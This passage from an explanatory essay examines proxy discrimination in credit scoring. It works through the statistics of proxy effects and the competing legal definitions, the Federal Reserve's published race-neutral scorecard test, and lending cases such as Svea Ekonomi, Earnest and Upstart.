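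A proxy effect can also cancel an input's own effect. Suppose that area X instead attracts older people, who default 10 percentage points less often than younger people, and that the other numbers stay the same. The weight on the area is then 0.05 − 0.06, or −0.01. A reader would conclude that the area hardly matters, although people in X default 5 percentage points more often than people of the same age elsewhere.

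### Many weak signals

An analyst would suspect a postcode immediately, but would be less likely to suspect an input that barely differs between groups. Many such inputs together can reveal group membership about as well as a postcode does. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which correlated slightly with being female in the United States. A visit to one site is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a whole browsing history is much stronger evidence. *Classification* explains that if a model was using the protected attribute and the builder removes it, training on enough other inputs will recover it in a different form, which researchers call a *redundant encoding*.

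Suppose each input follows a bell curve in both of two equal groups, and the group averages are half a standard deviation apart. That is a correlation of only 0.24 with group membership. The best possible guess about a person's group would then be right this often:

| Number of inputs | Inputs otherwise unrelated | Inputs correlated at 0.3 within each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 79% | 66% |
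| 100 | 99% | 67% |

Ten inputs that are unrelated to one another together do almost as well as area X, which is right 80 percent of the time. When the inputs overlap, as the columns of a credit file do, most of the later ones repeat information from the earlier ones.

When a linear regression omits a group attribute, the inputs can reproduce part of its effect as a gap in average predicted risk. That part equals the attribute's effect times the share of the variation in group membership that the inputs together explain. Area X explains 36 percent of the variation, so it reproduces 3.6 of the 10 omitted percentage points. The ten unrelated inputs together explain 38 percent and reproduce 3.8 points. An analyst who checked the rows one at a time could still dismiss all ten, because being one standard deviation higher on any one of them adds less than 0.8 of a point of proxy effect.

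Little evidence exists on how strong joint proxies are in large real datasets. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, looked for them in the health records of 5.2 million Americans who had stated their race or ethnicity. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict race or ethnicity from names and home locations, and then added over 1,000 other inputs, including diagnoses, insurance plans and vital signs. The average AUC across racial groups, which measures how well the model ranks members of a group above non-members, rose only from 0.893 to 0.907. Without names and locations, the other inputs never did as well.

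This is good evidence against the idea that any sufficiently large dataset reveals race almost perfectly, but an imperfect proxy can still do harm in lending. Area X misidentifies one person in five and still more than doubles the weight. Cheng and colleagues also cite a study of Boston mortgage applications in which ordinary credit-pricing inputs predicted race better than ZIP codes did. People can't always see the signal. Cheng and colleagues cite another study, in which models used clinical notes to tell black and white patients apart with an AUC of up to 0.83, while more than 40 physicians who read the same notes could not.

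A scorecard adds its rows separately, so it cannot use information that exists only in a combination of inputs unless the builder creates a row for that combination. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of the language someone speaks at home, which is much more informative about whether they are an immigrant once we also know the country. A complex model can discover this combination by itself. A short list of carefully chosen inputs gives further protection, and *Classification* notes that such a list may contain no good redundant encoding if its inputs are roughly independent. But a scorecard can still add up many weak signals, and the ten inputs above only need to be added together to form a proxy.

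### What counts as proxy discrimination

Even if we knew everything about the borrowers in the example, including which world they live in, people would still disagree about whether a lender that uses area X is discriminating by proxy.

The broadest definition calls any input a proxy if it is correlated with the protected attribute. Under this definition, Area X is a proxy in both worlds. Tschantz objects that almost any two interesting variables are at least weakly correlated, so the definition covers nearly everything. Correlation also depends on the population. An input might be uncorrelated with race worldwide, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. It isn't obvious which population should count for a lender that operates in all of these places.

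Requiring a strong correlation narrows the definition of a proxy. The FDIC has described a factor "so highly correlated with a prohibited basis" that it serves as a proxy, as quoted by Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*. But Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, says there is no obvious point at which correlation becomes worrying, and no self-evident point at which an input's relevance to the decision justifies using it despite the correlation.

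Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, focus instead on why the input is useful. They define a neutral practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness comes at least partly from that unequal effect. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for cancer-related gene variants. Members probably have a family history of these cancers, and membership would stop predicting claims if the model included their genes. The insurer therefore discriminates by proxy on genetic grounds. It probably doesn't do so on racial grounds, even if most of the people who pay more are black, because membership would predict claims just as well if the model included race.

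By this test, area X is a proxy in the mixed world, where its weight would fall from 0.11 to 0.05 if the lender added group membership, but not in the area-only world. This distinction seems right, since it follows the difference that caused the errors in the table. It also closely fits the omitted-variable formula.

Prince and Schwarcz expect the problem mainly from artificial intelligence. They think people seldom discriminate by proxy unintentionally, and that checking obvious stand-ins such as ZIP codes usually prevents it. The area example suggests this is too optimistic about simple models, because a regression with a single input produced the proxy effect without anyone intending it. Prince and Schwarcz note that the danger is smaller when the protected attribute itself stands in for something a lender could record. If group 1 defaults more only because its members have less in savings,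 adding savings to the scorecard would remove the area variable's proxy effect.

Law professor Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, wants courts to compare models by their total *proxy power*. The title refers to a 2023 ruling in which the US Supreme Court struck down race-based university admissions but let universities consider how race had affected an applicant's life. The court repeated an older principle that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", which Fagan takes to require some limit on proxies. In Fagan's lending example, a bank predicts default from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they hold, and each input explains half of the variation. When a statistician adds marital status, it explains all of the variation, and the other two inputs lose all their predictive power.

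Fagan would not ban all such inputs. If two models predict equally well, the lender should use the one with less proxy power. If the alternative is slightly less accurate, lawmakers could set a cap on proxy power and adjust it as they learn more. A court can compare two models without deciding what a proxy is, which makes the question more practical. But the answer then depends on which alternatives someone has found, so the bank could lawfully use surname changes until somebody proposes a better input. Fagan would leave that search mostly to plaintiffs, provided they can get the data.

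US credit regulators have adopted a much narrower test. Their 2026 commentary on the federal credit-discrimination law covers neutral criteria only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people on protected grounds. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, quotes the commentary in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. A lender that fitted area X in good faith would pass this test in both worlds.

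Tschantz compares these and other definitions and breaks them into separate conditions: the input can predict the protected attribute; the model uses the input; the final decisions are unequal; the input makes them unequal; and the model uses the input because of its link to the attribute, or because the attribute itself is unavailable. Tschantz finds no subset of these that is clearly necessary and sufficient, and concludes that the term "proxy discrimination" is more apt the more of them hold. That is a sensible guide to ordinary usage, but it doesn't give a lender a clear limit to comply with.

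### When the input is also a real cause of default

Inputs that affect repayment and also correlate with race are the hardest to classify. Income is the clearest example, because average incomes in the United States differ by race.

If correlation with race is enough to make an input a proxy for it, then income is a proxy for race. Tschantz uses a medical example to show why this sounds wrong. A test for the gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia is correlated with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict the disease is plainly interested in the variant. Calling the test a proxy for race would misdescribe what the doctor is doing, however strong the correlation.

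Prince and Schwarcz's definition works well for the medical test, because adding race to the prediction would not make the variant less informative. It is harder to apply to income. Suppose income has a weight of 0.11, of which 0.10 is its own effect and 0.01 comes from race. Its usefulness then derives "at least in part" from race, so the definition, read literally, makes the lender a proxy discriminator. Few inputs are likely to have a proxy effect of exactly zero, so the definition needs a threshold, which it lacks, or should apply only to the part of the weight that comes from race.

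Barocas and Selbst (2016) describe this type of input in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. In a passage that Prince and Schwarcz quote, they observe that criteria genuinely relevant to a rational decision may also be reliable proxies for class membership. An employer's criteria can then sort people correctly by both ability and race. Prince and Schwarcz complain that most writers, including Barocas and Selbst, do not distinguish this case from one where an input predicts only because of race. They are right that the two differ by definition, but they can look identical in the data, and a refused applicant gets the same letter in both cases.

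Under Fagan's approach, the lender could keep income unless another model predicted as well with less proxy power. Fagan expects courts to accept income, debt and credit scores as inputs because they are strongly connected with repayment, and the law has usually allowed them. Under the earlier federal commentary, which Fagan quotes, a minimum income for an overdraft would probably be lawful, even though it would exclude women and minority applicants at a higher rate, provided the lender could show that income was related to creditworthiness. As of 2022, according to Kumar and colleagues, nobody had successfully challenged credit scores for their unequal effects. They attribute this partly to regulators' generous view of business necessity and partly to lenders' credible argument that scoring gives minority applicants more credit than other methods do.

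Lenders can defend such inputs on practical as well as legal grounds. A lender has to judge whether people can repay, and if it ignored income it would make loans that borrowers could not afford. Even the model in the mixed world is right on average about the residents of area X, 23 percent of whom default. A readable card also helps the lender defend an input, because the lender can point to the input's row and explain its purpose. Sandy and colleagues argue that a lender with an opaque model may be unable to justify whatever stand-in for race the model has picked up.

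An input's correlation with default cannot show that the input is legitimate, because the correlation would exist whether the input measured something relevant to repayment or only stood in for a protected trait. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich make this point in a mock court opinion, quoted by Prince and Schwarcz, about police recruitment in the animal city of the film *Zootopia*. The recruiting model's factors might measure traits that make a good officer and happen to be unevenly distributed among species, or they might predict performance only because they measure species. The fictional judge cannot tell from the record which is true. Grimmelmann and Westreich would require the employer to explain why its factors predict performance, and would treat an employer that can't as if it had used the protected attribute.

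Lenders would find that standard hard to meet. Almost anyone can tell a plausible story about why income matters, but that story may be true of only 5 of the weight's 11 points. Better data would help but can't settle every case. For example, when an input and a protected attribute predict equally well, a ridge penalty can split the weight between them. Tschantz points out that an analyst will then conclude that whichever one they start with is a proxy for the other.

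Prince and Schwarcz also reject the argument that accuracy excuses a proxy. Some laws forbid discrimination even when it is statistically rational, as when an insurer charges people more for health insurance because of their genes. These laws are meant to protect people from particular outcomes, and a proxy produces the same outcomes. Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, whom Tschantz discusses, are more hesitant. They think the law forbids rational discrimination partly because its open use reinforces hostile attitudes. An unnoticed proxy can't have that effect, though they admit that somebody will eventually notice it.

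Grimmelmann and Westreich warned that a rule based only on what employers know about their models would discourage them from examining models that seem to work. The 2026 credit rule gives lenders a similar incentive. A lender that discovers a proxy effect of 6 points and keeps the input anyway gives a court some evidence of intent, which it could have avoided by never measuring the effect.

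## What one fully published scorecard did to different groups

In 2003, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to study how credit scoring affects different groups. The Fed's economists matched a national sample of credit files with Social Security records, which gave them default records by race, sex and age that US lenders seldom have. Because commercial scorecards are secret, they also built their own. *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (2010), by three of these economists, Avery, Brevoort and Canner, contains the bins and weights, so a reader can compare them with their effects on each group.

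### Three cards built by fixed rules

The credit bureau TransUnion supplied the files of 301,536 anonymous people as of June 2003 and December 2004. Avery and colleagues worked mainly with the 232,467 who had both of two commercial credit scores. The 312 candidate inputs per person all came from the credit file, so none recorded income or savings. People who fell 90 days or more behind on an account during the 18 months counted as bad, and those who were never late, apart from an isolated 30-day delay, counted as good. The Social Security Administration found 90 percent of the scored people in its records, which gave the age and sex of virtually all of those found and the race or ethnicity of almost 97 percent.

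Commercial builders use a good deal of judgement, but the economists used an algorithm so that they could repeat the process on other samples. It divided each input into bins with significantly different default rates and kept risk moving in one direction across the bins. It then added inputs one at a time until the next one would have improved the separation of good from bad borrowers by less than 0.75 percent.

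Like most commercial scorecard builders, the economists divided people among several cards. People with at most two accounts went on a "thin" card. Of the rest, anyone with a 90-day delinquency, a public record such as a bankruptcy, or a debt of more than $50 in collection went on a "dirty" card, and everyone else went on a "clean" one. Each card has nine or ten inputs. They converted the scores to percentiles, so 50 is the median for the whole sample.

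No lender used these scorecards, but they resemble the ones lenders used. Each group's average score on them was generally within 2 points of its average on both commercial scores.

### The same weights at three cut-offs

The average score was 54.2 for non-Hispanic white people, 54.5 for Asian people, 37.9 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for black people. Women averaged 50.2 and men 49.2. The largest gap was between age groups, with people under 30 averaging 32.5 and people aged 62 or over averaging 67.7.

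Applicants experience a cut-off, not an average. Avery and colleagues report how many members of each group fall in each quarter of the scores, which is enough to work out whom a lender would approve at three cut-offs if everyone in the sample applied and only the score counted:

| Lender approves scores above the | White | Black | Hispanic | Black to white ratio | Hispanic to white ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
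| 25th percentile | 79.7% | 38.7% | 61.9% | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 50th percentile | 55.8% | 14.8% | 30.7% | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 75th percentile | 30.1% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The ratios are adverse impact ratios, meaning one group's approval rate divided by another's. Every weight is the same in all three rows, but the ratio for black people compared with white people falls from about a half to about a sixth. For people under 30 compared with those aged 62 or over, it falls from 0.65 to 0.31 and then to 0.03, because hardly anyone under 30 scores in the top quarter.

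The effect of raising the cut-off also depends on how we measure the disparity. The gap between black and white approval rates is 41 percentage points at the two lower cut-offs and 25 at the highest. The lender refuses black people 3 times as often as white people at the lowest cut-off and 1.4 times as often at the highest. Raising the cut-off therefore narrows the disparity by both of these measures, but it widens the ratio between white and black approval rates.

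### Much of the gap comes from which card people are on

The Federal Reserve's report to Congress, which used a slightly different version of the cards, split the average gap between black and white people into parts. Of 28.3 points, only 11.0 came from differences between people on the same card, and 7.7 of those came from payment history. The other 17.3 points arose because black people were more often on the thin and dirty cards, where scores are lower. The counts that Avery and colleagues give for each card show how large the difference was:

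| Card | Went bad, among people used to fit the weights | White people on this card | Black people on this card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.4% | 64% | 24% |
| Thin | 34.8% | 7% | 14% |
| Dirty | 64.7% | 29% | 63% |

The rule that assigns people to scorecards can matter more than most rows on the scorecards, though it isn't listed on any of them. A hypothetical borrower has never paid late and has five accounts with an average age of five years. Balances on two credit cards use 25 percent of their combined $12,000 limit, and neither card is more than half used. The borrower's credit limits and original loan amounts total $20,000, and lenders have checked the file twice. The weights on the clean scorecard add up to log-odds of 3.17, a predicted risk of 4 percent.

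Now suppose a medical bill for $150 goes to collection and nothing else changes. The borrower moves to the dirty card, where the weights add up to 1.59, a risk of 17 percent. On a scale where 20 points double the odds, the bill would lower the score by 46 points. The dirty card's row for such debts accounts for only 13 of those points. The other 33 come from the dirty card's different constant and weights.

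A careful reader could work this out from all three tables and the sorting rule, but could not tell how many members of each group it affects.

By contrast, most of the gap between young and old arises between people on the same card. On the clean card, the average age of a person's accounts contributes most to the gap.

### Fitting the weights with race held constant

To test for proxies, Avery and colleagues kept the same inputs and bins but refitted the weights in two "race-neutral" ways. One used only non-Hispanic white people. The other used everyone but gave each racial group its own constant, which they left out when calculating scores. Both methods prevent an input from being given weight just because one group defaults more often than another. If an input had been a proxy for being black, refitting should change its weight and raise black people's scores.

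Average scores hardly changed. Black people's average rose by 0.07 of a point with separate constants and by 0.10 with the white-only weights. White people's rose slightly more, so the gap widened a little. In the Federal Reserve's report, only about 2 percent of people had scores that changed by 5 points or more. Holding sex constant changed the average scores of men and women by less than 0.2 of a point. The largest changes were among people whose race or sex was missing from the records. For example, the 36,352 people of unknown race lost about 0.7 of a point. Avery and colleagues concluded that there was little or no evidence of proxies for race, ethnicity or sex.

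Retail-store accounts show why sex made so little difference. Several of the 312 inputs described these accounts and were more closely related to being female than to default. They could have served as proxies for sex, but they predicted default too weakly for the algorithm to select them.

For race, the Federal Reserve attributes the result mainly to the fact that no input on the cards had a correlation above 0.1 with any racial or ethnic group. That explanation seems incomplete, because the average scores of black and white people differ by 28.6 points, about one standard deviation. The inputs together are clearly related to race, even if each one is only weakly related.

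Another reason is that the sample contained relatively few black people, and a small group can face a large disparity while having little effect on the weights. A group that makes up 9 percent of the sample is fairly uncommon at most values of any input, which limits the proxy effect in the omitted-variable formula. In the earlier example of area X, the proxy effect was 6 percentage points when the groups were equal in size. If group 1 made up 9 percent of borrowers and 80 percent of it still lived in X, the proxy effect would be 2.6 points. A lender that refused everyone in X would still approve 20 percent of group 1 and 80 percent of group 0.

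The Federal Reserve also found that black borrowers fell seriously behind more often than other people with the same score. This may seem to contradict the lack of a proxy effect, but it is consistent with it. If the inputs had been perfect proxies for race, the weights would have made black borrowers' scores even lower, and the difference at each score would have disappeared.

### What the authors mean by "disparate impact"

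Avery and colleagues say that an input has a disparate impact if it predicts default by "acting as a surrogate for group membership", which we have been calling a proxy effect. The legal doctrine of disparate impact starts instead from the unequal outcome, and an approval ratio of 0.27 is very unequal. In its report to Congress, the Federal Reserve avoided this ambiguity by using a separate term, "differential effect", and explained that this statistical concept need not match the legal one.

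The difference matters when people quote the result. FICO's *Do credit scores have a disparate impact on racial minorities?* cites the 2010 paper to argue that credit scoring produces no disparate impact. FICO sells credit scores, so it has an interest in that answer. It also describes the race-neutral models as separate models for Hispanic, black and Asian people, but the test included no such models. The Federal Reserve Board explains in a footnote to the report that only the white sample was large enough for its own model, and that the choice of group may affect the conclusions.

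The test compared weights fitted to everyone with weights fitted to white people, who made up about three-quarters of those whose race was known. Such weights will usually be similar, so the test didn't show that the weights which suit white borrowers also suit black ones. An earlier study by Fair Isaac, as FICO was then called, comes closer to testing this. According to the Federal Reserve, it used about 800,000 credit files and built a separate scorecard for people in postcodes where at least 70 percent of residents were black or Hispanic. The same inputs predicted default there as in the whole sample, in much the same order of importance. That is some reassurance, although many people in those postcodes belonged to neither group and many black and Hispanic people lived elsewhere.

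### Account age, where the proxy effect ran backwards

On these cards, account age earned fewer points because it stood in for being old, although the obvious suspicion is that it would earn more.

On the clean card, the most common bin for average account age is 16 to 33 months among people under 30 and 110 to 152 months among people aged 62 or over. The baseline weights of these bins differ by 0.72, which doubles the odds of repayment. Avery and colleagues then fitted the weights in three ways that held age constant, and the difference grew to about 0.97 each time, which multiplies the odds by 2.6. In the omitted-variable formula, the input's own effect is about 0.97 and its proxy effect is about −0.25.

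Their explanation is that account age predicts default better among people of the same age than among people of different ages. If a person's accounts are two years old on average, that may reflect only their youth if they are 25, but at 60 it could mean that earlier accounts ended badly. A model that doesn't use age has to give both people the same points for account age. Because many young people have harmless short histories, the model understates the risk that a short history can signal in older people.

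With age held constant, average scores fell by 0.3 to 0.5 points for people under 30 and rose by 1.2 to 1.4 points for people aged 62 or over. The proxy effect had been helping the young at the expense of the old, so removing it would widen the gap between them.

Removing account age from the card would do the reverse. The Federal Reserve dropped each input in turn and refitted the card with the rest. Most groups' average scores changed by a point or less, because correlated inputs made up for the missing one. Account age was the exception. Without it, people under 30 on the clean card gained 5.4 points, and their gap with people aged 62 or over shrank by about a quarter. Recent immigrants (people aged at least 30 who had applied for a Social Security number within the previous ten years) gained 6.7 points, which cut their gap with people born in the United States from 14.6 points to 7.6.

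A fair-lending analyst could therefore use the same row to recommend either dropping account age to reduce the disparity or giving it more weight to remove the proxy effect. The Federal Reserve called dropping it counterproductive, since it already had too little weight, and warned of a loss of accuracy. When the Federal Reserve dropped account age from the clean card, 46 percent of people's scores moved by at least a point toward worse prediction, and 30 percent moved toward better prediction.

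Recent immigrants have the best case for a change in how they are scored. They repaid more reliably than other people with the same scores, because their US credit files looked like those of young people while they repaid like others of their own age. A short US file leaves out, for example, the 20 years that a 45-year-old spent borrowing in another country. The proxy effect for age did not cause the problem, since it raised recent immigrants' scores slightly. The Federal Reserve suggested adding foreign credit histories, or rent and utility payments, to the files.

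The 2010 paper attributes the age effect to this one input, which may be too simple. When the Federal Reserve replaced only the weights for account age with age-neutral ones, the effect nearly vanished for young people and recent immigrants, but it fell by only half for people aged 62 or over, so other inputs must have contributed. Avery and colleagues still recommended leaving the scorecard unchanged. They judged the harm small, and their preferred remedy, fitting the weights with age held constant, required data that lenders generally lacked.

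### Rebuilding the cards from scratch

Avery and colleagues reran the whole algorithm, letting it choose new bins and inputs each time, because fitting new weights to the same inputs would miss any proxy effect that had kept an input off the card. They did this in eight settings: two held race constant, three held age constant and three held sex constant.

The resulting tables are quite different. On the clean card, account age was the only one of the nine original inputs that the algorithm selected every time. The share of credit-card and credit-line limits in use, which many people consider central to a credit score, appeared in only two of the nine versions, one of which was the original.

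Most of the changes were minor. In the race-neutral versions of the clean card, the share of all credit in use replaced the share of card and credit-line limits in use. On the dirty card, the number of accounts with a late payment in the past 18 months replaced the number in the past 12. These new variables are near-duplicates of the old ones, and average scores rose by only 0.12 to 0.14 of a point for black people and by about the same for white people.

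The number of times lenders had checked a person's file was not on the original dirty card, but it appeared in all three versions that held sex constant. No similar input dropped out in its place, which made this change harder to dismiss than the others. Avery and colleagues thought it might indicate some proxy effect for sex, though the average scores of men and women again moved very little.

All of these cards had a row for account age, and the difference that affected groups was in that row's weights. A reader comparing two of the cards row by row would also find many other differences that had almost no effect on any group.

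### How far the results can be trusted

The Federal Reserve acknowledges weaknesses in its model. The sample was too small to set people aside for an independent test of the model's accuracy, and it allowed only three scorecards, fewer than commercial builders use. A proxy effect confined to a small part of the population could have been missed. The economy was also doing well during the 18 months. Many lenders combine credit history with income, collateral and other information, any of which could add a proxy or reduce a disparity.

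The final sample also left out some of the people who might have fared worst. About 17 percent of the original sample had no TransUnion score, usually because they had too few active accounts. The economists also could not observe how people would have repaid loans that lenders had refused them.

More fundamentally, the test takes the record of defaults as given. Suppose past discrimination left a family with less money to fall back on, and they missed payments after losing a job. Missed payments predict default among white borrowers too, so the race-neutral weights would penalise the family's missed payments just as heavily. The test would then show no proxy effect, although discrimination had helped to cause the default. The National Consumer Law Center makes this objection in *Past Imperfect*, which reports median wealth of $44,900 for black families and $285,000 for white families.

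The Federal Reserve's data give the objection some support. Black borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers with similar scores, and expensive loans are harder to repay. But interest rates and other loan terms explained almost none of the difference in repayment between people with the same score. The Federal Reserve could not test the role of wealth or job losses because it had no data on either for the people in the sample.

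### What later data show

No published study appears to have repeated the race-neutral test on a new scorecard with individual records of race. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) points to the main obstacle: the Federal Reserve used demographic data that the industry cannot get. Sandy and colleagues used the race-neutral approach on about 500,000 credit scores in North Carolina, but had to infer race from the racial make-up of each person's postcode.

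*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) repeated other parts of the study with far better data, linking credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. It used VantageScore 4.0, a commercial score that runs from 300 to 850. In 2020 the average score was 719 for white people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for black people. The groups were in the same order in 2003, under a different model.

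People of different races with the same score also repaid at different rates. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, against 47 percent of white people and 39 percent of Asian people. In this sense the score understates the difference in defaults between black and white borrowers, as it did in the Federal Reserve's data.

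VantageScore (2022), the company behind the score, had argued that its score showed no such bias. It compared default rates within each score band, using census data on people's postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and found that it came mainly from the use of postcodes. A calculation suggests why. If the rates are 61 percent for black residents and 47 percent for everyone else in every postcode, the average rate is 55 percent where 60 percent of residents are black and 48 percent where 10 percent are. The 14-point gap between the groups then appears as a 7-point gap between the postcodes.

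The new data also help explain why the defaults occur. The most common serious delinquencies among young adults were unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills that had gone to collection, followed by medical bills. On the Federal Reserve's cards, one such bill of more than $50 could move a person from the clean card to the dirty one. Income and wealth together explained at most about a third of the gap in delinquencies between black and white people. Where people grew up seems to matter more. Bakker and colleagues estimate that childhood surroundings account for at least half of the differences between hometowns. These findings weaken the claim that low income and wealth explain most of the racial gap, but they don't rule out a role for past discrimination, which also affected where families could live.

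### What a reader of the tables would have concluded

Someone with only the printed cards could have seen that they have no rows for race, sex or age, and that late payments matter a great deal. On the clean card, a person who has never been late has log-odds 2.70 higher than one who was late this month, the widest range of any row. A reader could also have guessed that young people would score lower, because the two highest bins for account age start at nearly 13 years. Those bins contained 31 percent of the people aged 62 or over on that card and nobody under 30.

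The same reader might well have raised a false alarm about the input for loans from finance companies, which often lend to people whom banks refuse. On the dirty card, four or more such open loans lower the log-odds by 1.10. The Federal Reserve found that the weights were virtually the same with race held constant, although critics had suspected that inputs of this kind unfairly penalised black borrowers. When Avery and colleagues removed the input from the card, black people gained only 0.11 of a point relative to white people.

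The reader would probably have been right to suspect account age but wrong about the direction of its proxy effect. They would have thought the weights made older people's scores too high, when the scores were actually too low. The reader could also easily have overlooked the effect on recent immigrants, because noticing it requires thinking of someone who is 45 and has had a US credit card for only two years.

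## Cases in which place or schooling stood in for a protected attribute

No lender used the Federal Reserve's cards. In systems that lenders have used, regulators and campaigners have repeatedly objected to scoring applicants on where they live and where they studied.

### From red maps to ZIP codes

In the 1930s the US government created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, which refinanced mortgages, and the Federal Housing Administration, which insured them. The corporation's appraisers mapped more than 200 cities and coloured the neighbourhoods they thought riskiest red. They counted black residents against an area and said so in their notes. *Redlining*, the denial of credit to whole neighbourhoods, gets its name from such maps. Historians still disagree about how much the maps themselves changed lending. The federal programmes helped many families buy homes, but white households received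 most of the benefit, according to *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), by the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax.

Congress banned racial discrimination in housing loans in 1968 and in other credit in 1976, but a scorecard could still include a row for the applicant's ZIP code. In *Credit Scoring Systems* (1982), the marketing professor Noel Capon reprinted a national retailer's scoring table with such a row, visible to anyone who had the table. Capon objected that scorecard builders accepted whatever predicted repayment without asking why it did.

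Relman Colfax point out that American neighbourhoods are so segregated that whatever a small area adds to a prediction may come simply from its correlation with race. As with area X, the points a scorecard assigns to a ZIP code don't show whether this is the case. US lenders now routinely remove such inputs before they fit a model.

### Svea Ekonomi and the rural Finn

In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no payment defaults in the company's records or in the credit register. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that Svea first told him it didn't have to justify the decision, then said it had based the decision on a score from an outside service.

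The service gave points for sex, age, first language and place of residence. It based the points on the share of each population group that had a poor credit record. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Svea did not ask about the applicant's income.

This was a simple points system, and a poor one even statistically. Suppose 8 percent of men and 5 percent of women have bad credit records. Those figures would help a lender that knew nothing else about an applicant, but Svea had already checked this man's record and found it clean. It needed to know how often men and women *with clean records* default later, and those two rates could differ much less than the rates for all men and all women.

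Anyone who had the table could read its rows, but the applicant did not have it. The one clue the company had given him concerned his place of residence. He complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and then took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The company's country manager told the Finnish news site MTV Uutiset that the customer believed his residence had decided the matter because the company had "expressed it badly", and that residence was only one component of the score.

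The tribunal ruled against Svea on 21 March 2018 (European Data Protection Board, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*). It gave the company six months to stop and set a €100,000 fine, payable only if it didn't. Svea said it would appeal but never did.

The tribunal judged each input separately, and Finland's financial supervisor summarised the results for other banks in a 2020 notice. According to the notice, a lender may never use sex, but age may be acceptable, mainly for young applicants. The tribunal found the use of first language particularly reprehensible (FIN-FSA, 2020). It reasoned that scoring by language would in practice sort people by ethnicity. On residence, it held that Svea had not shown that figures for an area prove anything about one resident's ability to repay.

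This case mostly concerned the open use of protected attributes, and *Algorithms in credit scoring*, from Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports a finding of direct multiple discrimination. The proxies were residence, and language as a stand-in for ethnic origin. The case is still useful because the scorecard's rows were so easy to recognise. The ombudsman, quoted by Equinet, called it the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending, but said that, as far as the office knew, other lenders scored people in similar ways.

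### Judging graduates by their college's defaults

A college's cohort default rate is the share of its former students who default on federal student loans soon after they start repaying. The US Department of Education publishes the figure as a check on colleges, but some private lenders used it to judge applicants. If 12 percent of a college's borrowers default, a lender using the rate also marks down the 88 percent who don't. The rate also includes students who dropped out, while many refinancing applicants have a degree and have made payments for several years.

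Relman Colfax trace objections to this input back to 2007, when Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, compared its use to mortgage redlining and said lenders were judging students by their "school neighborhood". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer-credit regulator, criticised the input in 2012 because of its possible effect on minority students. In 2014 the FDIC found that the student lender Sallie Mae had broken the federal credit-discrimination law by using it, and prohibited the company from continuing.

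Earnest, another student lender, launched its refinancing loans the following year. The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a 2025 settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes the original model as a "scorecard model". Staff chose the inputs and weights themselves, hypothesising that these would predict default. One input was the cohort default rate, which had its own subscore until 13 September 2017. A higher total score brought a lower interest rate.

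The attorney general alleged that this subscore penalised black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest had not discovered this because, according to the settlement, it never tested its models for disparate impact. Company policy required that the compliance officer receive written confirmation that each new input was lawful, but no employee ever sent any.

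Earnest denied the allegations and settled, so no court has ruled on them. It agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models every year, and stop using the cohort default rate and the rank of an applicant's school.

Earnest's lending process also included two practices that the scorecard's points did not show. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model on approvals and prices, and one might offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Until June 2023, a separate rule automatically rejected applicants who were neither US citizens nor green card holders (permanent residents).

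Deleting the row for cohort default rate may not have ended its influence. The attorney general alleged that Earnest designed the model for a later product, new student loans, at least partly to reproduce its past refinancing decisions. If those included decisions from before September 2017, the new model could have learned to penalise the same applicants through other inputs.

### Upstart's groups of colleges

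Upstart runs a lending platform for banks. Unlike a scorecard, its model uses machine-learning algorithms to combine its inputs, of which there were more than 1,500 in 2020. No outsider could read the model, but anyone who requested a quote could see that the form included a question about where they had studied.

The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested the model from outside by submitting 26 requests for quotes on behalf of a 24-year-old New Yorker with a bachelor's degree. It changed the college and kept details such as income, savings and employment the same. For a $30,000 loan, a graduate of Howard University, a historically black institution, would pay $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, which serves many Hispanic students, would pay $1,724 more than the New York University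 graduate.

Upstart replied that the requests were made over two and a half months, during which both its model and the credit report used in the requests had changed. It said these changes explained about half of the price differences, and that the Howard graduate had received a better rate than roughly half of the 26. The advocacy group disputed that the changes affected its results. Even by Upstart's estimate, the changes left about $1,750 of the Howard graduate's extra cost unexplained. The two examples can't show how black applicants fared overall, because real applicants differ in many other ways.

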